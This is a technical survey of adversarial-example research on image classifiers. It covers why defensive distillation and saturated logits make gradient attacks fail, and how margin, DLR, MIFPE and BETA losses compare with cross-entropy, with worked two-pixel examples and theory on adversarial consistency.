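The recorded probabilities contain information about how classes resemble each other, and training the second network on them was meant to stop it from overfitting and so remove the blind spots that attackers use.

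Defensive distillation looked very effective in its first tests. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that an attack that changes a small number of pixels succeeded on 97% of MNIST digits without the defence and on 0.45% with it. They also found that FGSM with ε = 0.3 fooled an ordinary network on 88.03% of digits, and a network distilled at a temperature of 100 on less than 1.5%.

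Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced these failures to the size of the logits. Cross-entropy pushes the network towards confident answers during training. Because the softmax divides the logits by 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The division is removed after training, but the logits stay large. They measured a mean l1 norm of 5.8 for the logits of an undistilled network and 482 for those of the distilled one, 83 times as large.

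This broke several attacks. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues stopped immediately because its gradient was zero. That is slightly surprising, since the attack aims at a chosen wrong class l, and the gradient with respect to the logits, p − e_l, should have entries near 1 and −1 when the classifier is confident in another class. The code probably computed the softmax probabilities first and then differentiated through them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a longer paper by Carlini and Wagner, attributes the failure to the gradient of the softmax output. The derivative of p_i with respect to z_j is p_i(1 − p_i) if i = j and −p_i p_j otherwise, and all of these are zero once one probability rounds to 1 and the rest to 0. The attack therefore loses its gradient even when the target class is wrong. Software that computes cross-entropy directly from the logits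 avoids this.

The pixel-changing attack failed for a different reason when it used logits instead of probabilities. It selects pixels that raise the target class's logit and lower the sum of the others, weighting all logit changes equally. If another class's logit rises from −100 to −90, that class still has practically no probability, but the increase counts heavily against changing the pixel. Making all the logits much larger made this problem worse.

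Carlini and Wagner repaired this attack by dividing the logits by T and then differentiating the probabilities. They also made two smaller changes to how the attack picks pixels. The repaired attack made the distilled network classify 96.4% of digits as a chosen wrong class, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an undistilled network, although they warn that they had tuned it for the distilled one.

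Their longer paper introduced three attacks that compare logits directly instead of using cross-entropy. These succeeded on every image for distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, even when targeting the most difficult wrong class. The paper concludes that distillation adds almost no value. That is a fair description of the MNIST results, where the average l2 perturbation rose from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 it nearly doubled, from 0.33 to 0.60, but 0.60 averages less than three brightness levels per value.

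The temperature made no difference to the true robustness. In the original evaluation, the attack's success on MNIST fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. But when Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and used their own l2 attack, the correlation between temperature and average perturbation size was −0.05.

Dividing the logits by T made the L-BFGS attack work on distilled networks, so it should also have made FGSM work. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that distillation still resisted FGSM after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Rounding is an unlikely cause, because the division returns the logits to the scale at which the network was trained. FGSM's budget was also large enough to reach adversarial images. On distilled MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's l∞ attack needed an average budget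 of only 0.14 when it could take the easiest wrong class, while FGSM had 0.3. Perhaps the gradient at the original image is a poor guide for such a long step, but neither paper tests this. The evidence for the result is also thin. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* cites Papernot and McDaniel, whose report gives FGSM's success at each temperature but does not mention dividing the logits during the attack.

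SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for an attack library, reproduces the main failure on a distilled MNIST network. PGD with cross-entropy (200 steps, ε = 0.3) fails to fool the network on all three digits tested. With a loss on the difference between logits, PGD succeeds on all three. Adversarial images computed on the teacher network, whose output probabilities were used to train the distilled network, also fool the distilled network on all three. Three images are a small sample, but the result agrees with the larger experiments.

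### Ordinary networks saturate too

Training can produce large logits without anyone intending it. Once a network classifies the training images correctly, scaling up its weights reduces the cross-entropy further, so the logits can keep growing unless training penalises large weights. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, looked for saturation in networks with no special defence. They found that many of the images on which attacks such as FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸, which means a logit gap of more than 18.

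They tried two repairs. The first divides the logits by a constant, as Carlini and Wagner had done. The second, which generally worked better, replaces the correct class in the loss with the second most likely class and steps in the direction that lowers the loss. In the two-pixel example at 1,000 times the scale, the target is class 2 and the backward pass starts from (1, −1, 0), so the gradient does not vanish. The input gradient is (−2,000, 1,000). Stepping against it brightens pixel 1 and darkens pixel 2, and the attack succeeds with ε = 0.15.

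Lee and Chandrakasan ran the modified attack on the images that were still classified correctly after the ordinary one. The table gives accuracies for some of their networks under an l∞ budget of 4/255. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Network | Unmodified images | FGSM | FGSM, then second-class target | PGD | PGD, then second-class target |
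|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 87.09% | 28.66% | 9.93% | 6.26% | 0.10% |
| 28-layer WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.65% | 21.90% | 11.34% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 28-layer WideResNet, SVHN | 95.42% | 49.74% | 45.46% | 4.06% | 3.73% |
| 50-layer WideResNet, TinyImageNet | 57.24% | 19.78% | 3.36% | 2.02% | 0.40% |

The effect is much larger for FGSM than for PGD, at least in percentage points. PGD starts from a random point and takes many steps, so it has more chances to reach a region where the gradient is usable.

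Saturation probably does not account for all of the drop. An attack that gets a second try at the surviving images can only lower the accuracy. Lee and Chandrakasan allowed for this with PGD by giving the ordinary attack extra random starts, but FGSM has no random start to repeat. Aiming at the second most likely class also changes the direction of the step. In the two-pixel example with its original logits, where rounding has no effect, this change of target makes FGSM succeed at ε = 0.15 because the step targets one rival class instead of two.

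Their test of weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, is better evidence for saturation. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the changed attack lowered accuracy under FGSM by 8.71 percentage points without weight decay and 4.48 points with it. For PGD, the drops were 0.87 and 0.19 points. Weight decay keeps the logits smaller, so the drops should shrink if saturation causes them. All the networks in the table were trained without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation, so the table probably overstates the problem for networks trained in the usual way.

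### The level-set model

The most extreme case among published defences is a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), whose training method adjusts the network's level sets, the surfaces on which its outputs are constant. Croce and Hein used it to show that the scale of the logits alone can make PGD fail. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an l∞ budget of 0.031, using the original logits and then the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. The classifier's true robustness was the same in all four runs.

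With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. After rescaling, far fewer entries were zero and the measured robust accuracy dropped sharply. An evaluator can therefore count the zeros in the gradient as a quick test before trusting an attack.

Yu and colleagues later measured the robustness of the same defence, again with 100 steps. The network classified 81.30% of unmodified images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy, but 40.07% under the margin loss, which is the logit gap with its sign reversed and involves no exponentials, and 39.77% under AutoAttack. The cross-entropy attack therefore missed adversarial examples for about half of the images that the network appeared to defend.

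The gap was much smaller for the other 14 CIFAR-10 models in their l∞ comparison, whose robust accuracy was 1.2 to 7.9 percentage points higher under cross-entropy than under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy on all 15 models to floating-point error, and they improve the attack by rescaling the logits at every step. This explanation is convincing for the level-set model but less so for the others, because rescaling also changes how the gradient weights the rival classes, and the experiment does not separate that effect from rounding.

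### When the step keeps the gradient's size

If an attack does not normalise its steps, saturation can stop it long before any value rounds to zero. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences and got past all of them. One was a detector that rejects an image if adding noise changes the classifier's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the predicted class. In its developers' evaluation, PGD at a budget of 0.1 succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with the margin loss.

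The difference between these two losses is usually a few percentage points, so Tramèr and colleagues read the code. The developers had left the sign operation out of their own PGD, so each step was proportional to the gradient. They later confirmed that this was intentional. The cross-entropy gradient can have a length of 10⁻⁵ or less when the classifier is confident, and as much as 1 when the top two classes are nearly tied. With a step size of 0.01, a gradient of length 10⁻⁵ moves the image by only 10⁻⁷, and changing one pixel value by a single brightness level would take tens of thousands of such steps. The margin loss avoids this because the length of its gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

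The same omission weakened the defence, because the detector counts attack steps to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, and without the sign operation this count depends heavily on the classifier's confidence. Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial images that reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without the detector rejecting any of them.

### Where rescaling is not enough

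Dividing the logits by a constant does not make cross-entropy attacks effective against every defence with abnormal logits. Another of the thirteen defences replaced cross-entropy in training with a loss based on distances. Each class has a fixed centre point, and its logit is the negative distance from the network's features to that point. The largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. This reminded Tramèr and colleagues of distillation, so they divided the logits by a large constant, but accuracy under attack only fell from 24% to 18%. When they attacked the distances directly, targeting each class in turn, accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

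A third defence combined several networks using an error-correcting code. Its implementation applied a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, then a logarithm, then a softmax, and the cross-entropy attack added another logarithm. Each function is harmless alone, but the sequence is numerically unstable. The developers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a loss on the logits, which cut accuracy to below 20%. Using several restarts and targets cut it to below 5%. The original paper had also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. This was a warning sign, because that budget lets an attacker turn every image the same shade of grey, and no classifier can then do better than chance.

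Saturation is one form of gradient masking, which is anything that makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the classifier robust. Other defences mask gradients with random operations or discontinuous functions, such as an activation that keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer. Rescaling does not help against discontinuities. Tramèr and colleagues defeated that activation by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, which reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

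## When the highest loss is not a wrong answer

Rounding can make a cross-entropy attack miss an adversarial example, but the attack can also miss one with exact arithmetic and an optimiser that always finds the highest loss within the budget. The image with the highest loss may still be one that the classifier gets right. This can happen only with three or more classes.

### Two classes

Suppose class 1 is correct and class 2 is the only rival, so the logit gap is m = z_1 − z_2. Take any attack loss L = φ(m) that depends on the logits only through this gap, where φ has a negative slope everywhere, so the loss rises as the gap shrinks. By the chain rule,

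∇_x L = φ′(m) ∇_x m

Here φ′(m) is a single negative number that multiplies every entry of ∇_x m, so sign(∇_x L) = −sign(∇_x m) for every such φ. FGSM therefore makes the same change to the image whichever of these losses the attacker picks.

For cross-entropy, φ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), which has slope −p_2. The margin loss, −m, has slope −1. At m = 10, the cross-entropy gradient is about 22,000 times shorter than the margin gradient, but both point the same way. PGD therefore produces identical images under the two losses if it starts from the same point, because each sign step is the same and the projection does not involve the loss. The losses can behave differently only if the attack uses the gradient's length or if the slope of φ is zero somewhere.

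For every such φ, the loss is also highest where the gap is smallest. If any allowed image has a negative gap, so does the image with the highest cross-entropy. With two classes, an attack that fully maximises cross-entropy therefore finds an adversarial example whenever one exists.

### The undecided range

For any number of classes K, a loss below log 2 guarantees a correct answer, and a loss above log K guarantees a wrong one. A loss above log K means that p_y is below 1/K. The other K − 1 classes then have an average probability above 1/K, so at least one of them is more probable than the correct class.

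When a classifier with K classes has a loss between log 2 and log K, its answer can be right or wrong. This range is empty for two classes, since both limits are log 2. It runs from 0.69 to 1.10 for three classes, to 2.30 for ten and to 6.91 for a thousand. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and each rival about 0.099. The answer is right and the loss is 2.21. If it gives the correct class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, the answer is wrong but the loss is 0.71.

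The upper limit of log K on the loss of a correctly classified image also shows when a perfect maximiser is sure to find an adversarial example. If a rival's logit exceeds the correct one by more than log(K − 1) at some allowed image, the loss there is above log K, so the allowed image with the highest loss must be misclassified. The maximiser can fail only if the rival's lead is at most log(K − 1) in every adversarial example within the budget. That threshold is about 0.69 for three classes and 2.2 for ten.

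### Four corners of the two-pixel example

The two-pixel example with ε = 0.15 is such a case. The highest loss in the allowed square is again at a corner.

| Image | Logits | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.65, 0.65) | 1, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.971 | Class 1 (correct) |
| (0.65, 0.35) | 1, 1.15, 0.15 | 0.951 | Class 2 (wrong) |
| (0.35, 0.65) | 1, 0.25, 1.05 | 0.926 | Class 3 (wrong) |
| (0.35, 0.35) | 1, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.795 | Class 1 (correct) |

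The highest loss in the square occurs at a corner that the classifier gets right, although it misclassifies two other corners. Cross-entropy depends on the sum of the rivals' exponentials, which is 2.34 + 2.12 = 4.46 at (0.65, 0.65) and 3.16 + 1.16 = 4.32 at (0.65, 0.35). The classifier gives a wrong answer only when a single rival's exponential exceeds the correct class's, which is 2.72. Brightening both pixels raises both rivals, but neither exponential reaches that value.

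An attack that stops at a local maximum of the loss can succeed here where one that finds the global maximum fails. About 6.5% of PGD's random starts lead to one of the two misclassified corners, because those corners are local maxima. Ten restarts would find at least one of them about half the time. But an evaluator who kept the restart with the highest loss would almost certainly discard the adversarial example and keep (0.65, 0.65). The code has to check the classifier's prediction for each restart, not just compare losses.

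The conflict also depends on the logit scale. Doubling all the logits changes no decisions, but the loss at (0.65, 0.35) becomes 0.929 and the loss at (0.65, 0.65) becomes 0.853, so an attack that perfectly maximises the loss now succeeds. A larger scale makes the sum of exponentials behave more like its largest term. But very large logits cause the rounding failures, so neither very small nor very large logits are ideal for cross-entropy.

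### The argument against a shared loss

Robey and colleagues treat this mismatch as a basic flaw in adversarial training, so they give the attacker and the developer different objectives. Cross-entropy is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the error, so a developer who minimizes it also limits the error, but an attacker who maximizes it may not cause one.

They illustrate the problem with two probability vectors like the ten-class pair above. One is nearly uniform, with the correct class slightly ahead. The other is split almost evenly between the correct class and one rival, with the rival ahead. As the number of classes grows, the loss for the nearly uniform vector increases without limit, while the loss for the wrong answer stays near log 2. They write that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the answer is still right. That is too strong for a classifier with a fixed number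 of classes K, since a loss above log K always means an error.

The paper's appendix has a full counterexample, a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes:

z_1 = −x_2, z_2 = −x_1, z_3 = x_1

The input is (0, −1), the correct class is 1, and the budget is an l2 distance of 0.8. The logits for classes 1, 2 and 3 start at 1, 0 and 0. Moving along x_1 raises the logit of one wrong class and lowers the other by the same amount, so the cross-entropy gradient has no x_1 component. The highest cross-entropy within the budget is 0.97, at (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier still picks class 1. An attack that targets only class 3 moves diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The classifier picks class 3 there, even though the cross-entropy is only 0.92.

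### BETA

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker maximise z_j − z_y, the logit of a wrong class j minus that of the correct class y, separately for each j. They prove that if the largest difference over all wrong classes and allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example, and otherwise none exists. This follows because a classifier is wrong exactly when some wrong class has the largest logit. Croce and Hein had already noted that the margin loss has a positive maximum whenever an adversarial example exists. Robey and colleagues' guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network may not find.

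Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), keeps a separate perturbation for each wrong class. At each step it uses a standard optimiser to increase the lead of each class, then projects each perturbation back into the budget. At the end it returns the perturbation with the largest lead. In the two-pixel example, BETA would reach (0.65, 0.35) for class 2, with a lead of 0.15, and (0.35, 0.65) for class 3, with a lead of 0.05. It would return the class 2 image.

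The separate perturbations matter because, if all the rival classes shared one perturbation, maximising the log of their summed exponentials relative to the correct class would give the same point as maximising cross-entropy.

Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 classifiers in RobustBench, with an l∞ budget of 8/255. With 30 steps and one start, BETA gave robust accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's and took about a fifth of the time on average. A targeted version of Auto-PGD, also with 30 steps and one start, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. A simple attack can therefore come very close to AutoAttack, but the comparison included no cross-entropy attack with the same amount of computation, so it does not show how much the loss contributed.

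Robey and colleagues attacked seven adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with 40 steps of ordinary PGD and with ten steps of BETA. At each network's best checkpoint, robust accuracy was 0.7 to 3.6 points lower under BETA. But BETA follows nine perturbations per CIFAR-10 image, so its ten steps use about 90 gradients to PGD's 40, and nine attempts are more likely to succeed than one, whatever the loss.

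### Training with BETA

Robey and colleagues train by perturbing each image with BETA and then taking an ordinary cross-entropy step on the weights. They wanted to avoid robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first learning-rate cut and then falls as training continues. The table compares some of their networks at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training with modified losses, and the number after each name is the number of attack steps per update.

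| Training method | Unmodified images, best | PGD (40 steps), best | PGD (40 steps), last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES-10 | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART-10 | 78.80% | 48.41% | 41.55% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA-10 | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-20 | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

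The BETA networks hardly deteriorate after their best checkpoint, while the PGD network loses 6.5 points under the PGD attack. It loses only 1.7 points under Auto-PGD, which was oddly weaker than plain PGD on the final network. The training methods are much closer at their best checkpoints, so a developer who stops training early gains little from BETA.

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's use of an improper loss. Their experiment changes both the loss and the number of perturbations per image, so it cannot separate their effects. A simple test would be to use two-class problems, where cross-entropy and the margin loss have the same maximisers. If the loss were the only cause, robust overfitting should not occur there. The paper reports results only for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

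BETA training also takes a lot of compute, because every update runs an attack for each wrong class, or nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2024, after winning the best paper award at a 2023 workshop on adversarial machine learning, according to EPFL's *Best paper award for LIONS @ AdvML-Frontiers'23* (2023).

### Which losses are adversarially consistent

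Other theoretical work examines whether minimising the loss is as safe for the developer as Robey and colleagues assume. Most of it covers two-class problems, where a classifier can output a single score whose sign gives the predicted class. A loss φ is adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, driving the average worst-case loss towards its lowest possible value also drives the worst-case error towards its lowest possible value. "Worst-case" here means after the attacker has made the most damaging change to each input that the budget allows.

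Without an attacker, many convex losses are consistent, including two-class cross-entropy. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) argued against convex losses for robust linear models. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues then showed in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for classifiers in general. They also warned that published papers contradicted each other, partly because they treated a score of exactly zero differently.

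Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. Under mild assumptions, φ is adversarially consistent if and only if some score α satisfies

½ φ(α) + ½ φ(−α) < φ(0)

Consider an input that is equally likely to belong to either class. The inequality requires the average loss at a score of α, on the left side, to be lower than the loss at a score of zero, on the right. No convex loss can satisfy this. Cross-entropy, for example, has an average loss of 0.813 at a score of 1 and a loss of 0.693 at a score of 0.

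Their counterexample shows that a classifier can have nearly the lowest possible worst-case cross-entropy and still be wrong on every attacked input. Let both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball of radius R, and let the attacker move any input by up to 2R, far enough to reach every other point in the ball. The classes are indistinguishable, so the best possible error is 50%, which a constant answer achieves. Now take a classifier with a score of 0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker can always move the input to a point where the score has the wrong sign, so the error is 100%. Yet the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. With scores even closer to zero, the loss approaches the minimum and the error stays at 100%.

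The ρ-margin loss and a sigmoid curve shifted to the right both pass the test. The ρ-margin loss is 1 for scores below 0, falls linearly to 0 at a score of ρ, and stays at 0 for higher scores. Neither loss is convex, and the ρ-margin loss is awkward to train with because its gradient is zero where it is flat.

BETA training has the same problem. With two classes, the perturbation with the largest lead also has the highest cross-entropy, so BETA's objective is the same as that of ordinary adversarial training, and the counterexample applies to both.

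### How close to the best error

The counterexample is contrived, and later work studies more ordinary data. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) bounds the excess error (how far the worst-case error is above its lowest possible value) in terms of the excess loss. The bounds cover convex losses such as cross-entropy if the data meet certain conditions.

The simplest case is when the two classes are more than 2ε apart, so a perfect robust classifier exists. Every input the attacker can turn into an error adds at least φ(0) to the total worst-case loss, and φ(0) is log 2 ≈ 0.693 for cross-entropy. The worst-case error is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by 0.693. If that loss is 0.05, the error is at most 7.2%.

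If the classes overlap, the bound depends on how ambiguous the inputs are after the best possible attack. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie in two separate intervals, and 75% of the inputs in each interval belong to its majority class. For this example, her general formula limits the excess error to about 20 times the excess cross-entropy. The multiplier grows without limit as the split approaches 50–50.

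In another example, the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. Cross-entropy is consistent when ε is less than half the distance between their centres. Once ε reaches that value, the attacker can shift the curves until they coincide. Always answering "class 1" is then as good as always answering "class 2", and consistency fails. In general, for data with a probability density, Frank's earlier work shows that convex losses are consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that do not affect the worst-case error.

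These results make cross-entropy look much safer for training than the counterexample does, but they describe classifiers whose loss is near the minimum, and real networks are often far from it. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 got at least 54% of images wrong under attack, so its average worst-case cross-entropy must have been at least 0.37. For a network like that, failing to reach a low loss is a bigger problem than any weakness in what a low loss would guarantee.

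Frank also proves a result for the case where the attacker shifts the data of both classes first and the developer then picks the best classifier for the shifted data. In this case, any shift that is optimal for raising the surrogate loss is also optimal for raising the error. This agrees with the two-class proof for a fixed classifier.

With more classes, causing errors and maximizing cross-entropy can again be different goals for the attacker. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives the attacker's problem for several losses. The error depends only on the most common class at each point, because the best classifier gets that class right and the others wrong, whereas cross-entropy depends on the whole mixture of classes. The paper's method computes the lowest worst-case cross-entropy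 that any classifier could reach on a given dataset, which gives developers a benchmark for a trained network.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves bounds on excess error for multi-class versions of the non-convex ρ-margin loss. For the usual convex losses, however, it shows that any bound valid for all data must allow an excess error of at least one half, no matter how close the loss is to its minimum.

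## Losses used in place of cross-entropy and what they gain

Replacing cross-entropy in PGD changes only the vector that starts the backward pass, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The common replacements differ in how much weight this vector gives the highest-scoring wrong class relative to the other wrong classes, and in whether it vanishes when the classifier is confident.

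### The margin loss

The margin loss is the logit gap with its sign reversed:

L_margin = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

The margin loss is z_r − z_y, where y is the true class and r is the other class with the largest logit. Its gradient with respect to the logits is 1 in position r, −1 in position y and 0 everywhere else, however confident the classifier is. Backpropagation to the input starts from this vector, so large logits don't make the input gradient vanish.

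Many researchers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. Their own version, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, aims at a chosen class t, and the attacker minimises it:

max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ)

With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once class t has the largest logit. A larger κ makes the attacker continue until that logit exceeds every other logit by κ.

The drawback of the margin loss is that its gradient involves only two logits. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang et al., 2022) argues that the attacker targets the wrong class with the highest logit at the current step, while another class might have led to a better adversarial example.

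### The difference-of-logits ratio

Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged. Croce and Hein wanted a loss with the same property, and proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) and so on, it is

L_DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

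The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive when it is wrong. If the denominator used the second-largest logit instead of the third, the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero. The loss therefore needs at least three classes.

Write m for the logit gap and D for the denominator. While the classifier is right, the gradient is

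∇L_DLR = (1/D) ∇z_(2) − ((D − m)/D²) ∇z_y − (m/D²) ∇z_(3)

A step along it raises the top rival, lowers the correct class and also lowers the third class. Cross-entropy does the opposite to the third class, because it raises every rival. In the two-pixel example, m is 0.3 and D is 0.4, so the coefficients are 2.5, −0.625 and −1.875, and the gradient is

2.5 × (2, −1) − 1.875 × (−1, 2) = (6.875, −6.25)

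Croce and Hein worried that an extreme logit scale could hide the gradient of the margin loss. In practice, this would happen only if the scale were so small that the gradient rounded to zero. Multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies the margin gradient by the same constant, and neither the sign step nor a normalised l2 step depends on the gradient's length. If DLR does better than the margin loss in an ordinary PGD attack, the third class in DLR's denominator is a more likely reason than its independence of scale.

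### Rescaled cross-entropy

Dividing the logits by a constant repairs cross-entropy on saturated classifiers, but the attacker has to find a suitable constant. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, choose the scale afresh for each image at each step. Their loss, MIFPE, is

L_MIFPE = CE(T · z / Δ, y), where Δ = z_(1) − z_(2)

CE is the ordinary cross-entropy, and T is a constant that they set to about 1. The code treats Δ as a fixed number and doesn't differentiate it. With c = T/Δ, and p_i^c for the softmax probabilities of the scaled logits, the gradient for a correctly classified image is

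∇L_MIFPE = c Σ_{i≠y} p_i^c ∇(z_i − z_y)

This is the cross-entropy gradient with different weights on the wrong classes. When T is 1, the gap between the two largest scaled logits is always 1, so the most likely wrong class has about 37% of the correct class's probability and nothing important rounds to zero. Every wrong class still contributes to the gradient, which Yu and Xu count as an advantage over the margin loss and DLR.

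The choice of T comes from an analysis of rounding error. For a two-class problem in 16-bit arithmetic, the relative error in the gradient is smallest when T is near 1. The error rises as T approaches 0 and reaches 100% at the logit gap where the exponentials round to zero.

The 2025 successor, T-MIFPE, replaces T = 1 with a value t* that Yu and colleagues recompute at every step. They start from the term that closes the logit gap, whose coefficient is c(1 − p_y^c). Rounding error has a fixed maximum size, so the upper bound on the relative error is lowest where this coefficient is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation with t* on both sides, which must be solved numerically. For two classes, t* is always about 1.28. In the two-pixel example it is 1.29, which gives a scale of 4.3, compared with 1/0.3, or about 3.3, for MIFPE.

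### The probability margin

Xie and colleagues take the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

L_PM = p_r − p_y

They show that its gradient is a weighted mix of two cross-entropy gradients:

∇L_PM = p_y ∇(−log p_y) + p_r ∇(log p_r)

The first is the ordinary untargeted gradient, and the second is the gradient of a targeted attack on the top rival. Adding the same two losses without weights gives the margin loss, because log p_r − log p_y equals z_r − z_y. Collecting terms gives a form that is easier to interpret:

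∇L_PM = p_r ∇(z_r − z_y) + (p_y − p_r) ∇L_CE

When the classifier is confident in the true class y, the cross-entropy term's weight, p_y − p_r, is near 1, so the attack pushes the input towards several other classes. As the probability p_r of the most likely other class approaches p_y, the weight shrinks to zero and only the margin gradient remains.

The probability margin does not prevent saturation, because the gradients of both its terms are zero when p_y rounds to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0.

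### One step on the two-pixel example

The Kullback-Leibler loss compares the model's probabilities for the perturbed image with those for the unmodified image. TRADES uses it to generate training perturbations. Its gradient is zero at the unmodified image, so the attack needs a random start, which can determine the direction of the next step. In the two-pixel example, the next sign step from (0.55, 0.45) brightens pixel 1 and darkens pixel 2, while from (0.55, 0.55) it brightens both.

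The table gives the result of one sign step from (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.15.

| Loss | Input gradient | Image after the step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0.336, 0.249) | (0.65, 0.65) | Class 1 (correct) |
| Margin | (2, −1) | (0.65, 0.35) | Class 2 (wrong) |
| DLR | (6.875, −6.25) | (0.65, 0.35) | Class 2 (wrong) |
| MIFPE, scale 3.3 | (0.965, 0.326) | (0.65, 0.65) | Class 1 (correct) |
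| T-MIFPE, scale 4.3 | (1.10, 0.25) | (0.65, 0.65) | Class 1 (correct) |
| Probability margin | (0.651, −0.281) | (0.65, 0.35) | Class 2 (wrong) |
| Kullback-Leibler | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | Class 1 (correct) |

The rescaled losses fail because their scale is still too small. Cross-entropy darkens pixel 2 only if class 2 has more than twice the probability of class 3. Their unscaled logits differ by 0.1, so the scale c must satisfy exp(0.1c) > 2, which requires c above about 6.9.

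MIFPE and T-MIFPE can give different results when they take repeated steps. With steps of 0.04 and no random start, both attacks first move to (0.65, 0.65), where the logit gap is 0.15. MIFPE's scale there is 6.7, just below the threshold, so it stays at that point. T-MIFPE's scale is about 8, so it starts to darken pixel 2 and reaches class 2 four steps later.

### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

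Carlini and Wagner made an early systematic comparison of attack objectives in 2016. To find the smallest l2 perturbation that makes a classifier output a chosen class t, they minimised the perturbation's length plus a constant c times an objective. They tried seven objectives on 1,000 random cases, searching for c in 20 rounds of 10,000 optimiser steps each. The results below are for MNIST and a randomly chosen wrong class, with one of their three ways of keeping pixels in range. Softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), is a smooth substitute for clipping at zero.

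| Objective | Average perturbation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy towards t | 4.35 | 100% |
| Probability margin, clipped at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| Softplus of the probability margin | 3.47 | 44% |
| 0.5 − p_t, clipped at zero | 4.03 | 55% |
| Another logarithm of p_t | 3.58 | 100% |
| Logit margin, clipped at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
| Softplus of the logit margin | 3.53 | 100% |

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy "the worst performing objective function", but in their table it is the worst only among the four objectives that always succeeded, where it needed perturbations about 25% longer than the logit margin did. Three objectives based on probabilities failed in about half the cases, and in at least three quarters when the target was the most difficult class. The averages for these three look good because they include only successful attacks.

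Their explanation also fits the failing objectives better than it fits cross-entropy. The target's probability is nearly flat around the original image and changes quickly near the boundary, so no single c suits the whole path. For the objective 0.5 − p_t, the average c was a million. They extend the argument to cross-entropy, but if the attacker computes that loss from the logits, its gradient with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 at the start.

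The table gives the other logarithmic objective as −log(2p_t − 2), which is undefined for any probability. If Carlini and Wagner meant −log(2p_t), it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and should have the same gradient. Yet this objective produced perturbations nearly as small as the logit margin's, so some of cross-entropy's poor result may come from an implementation detail.

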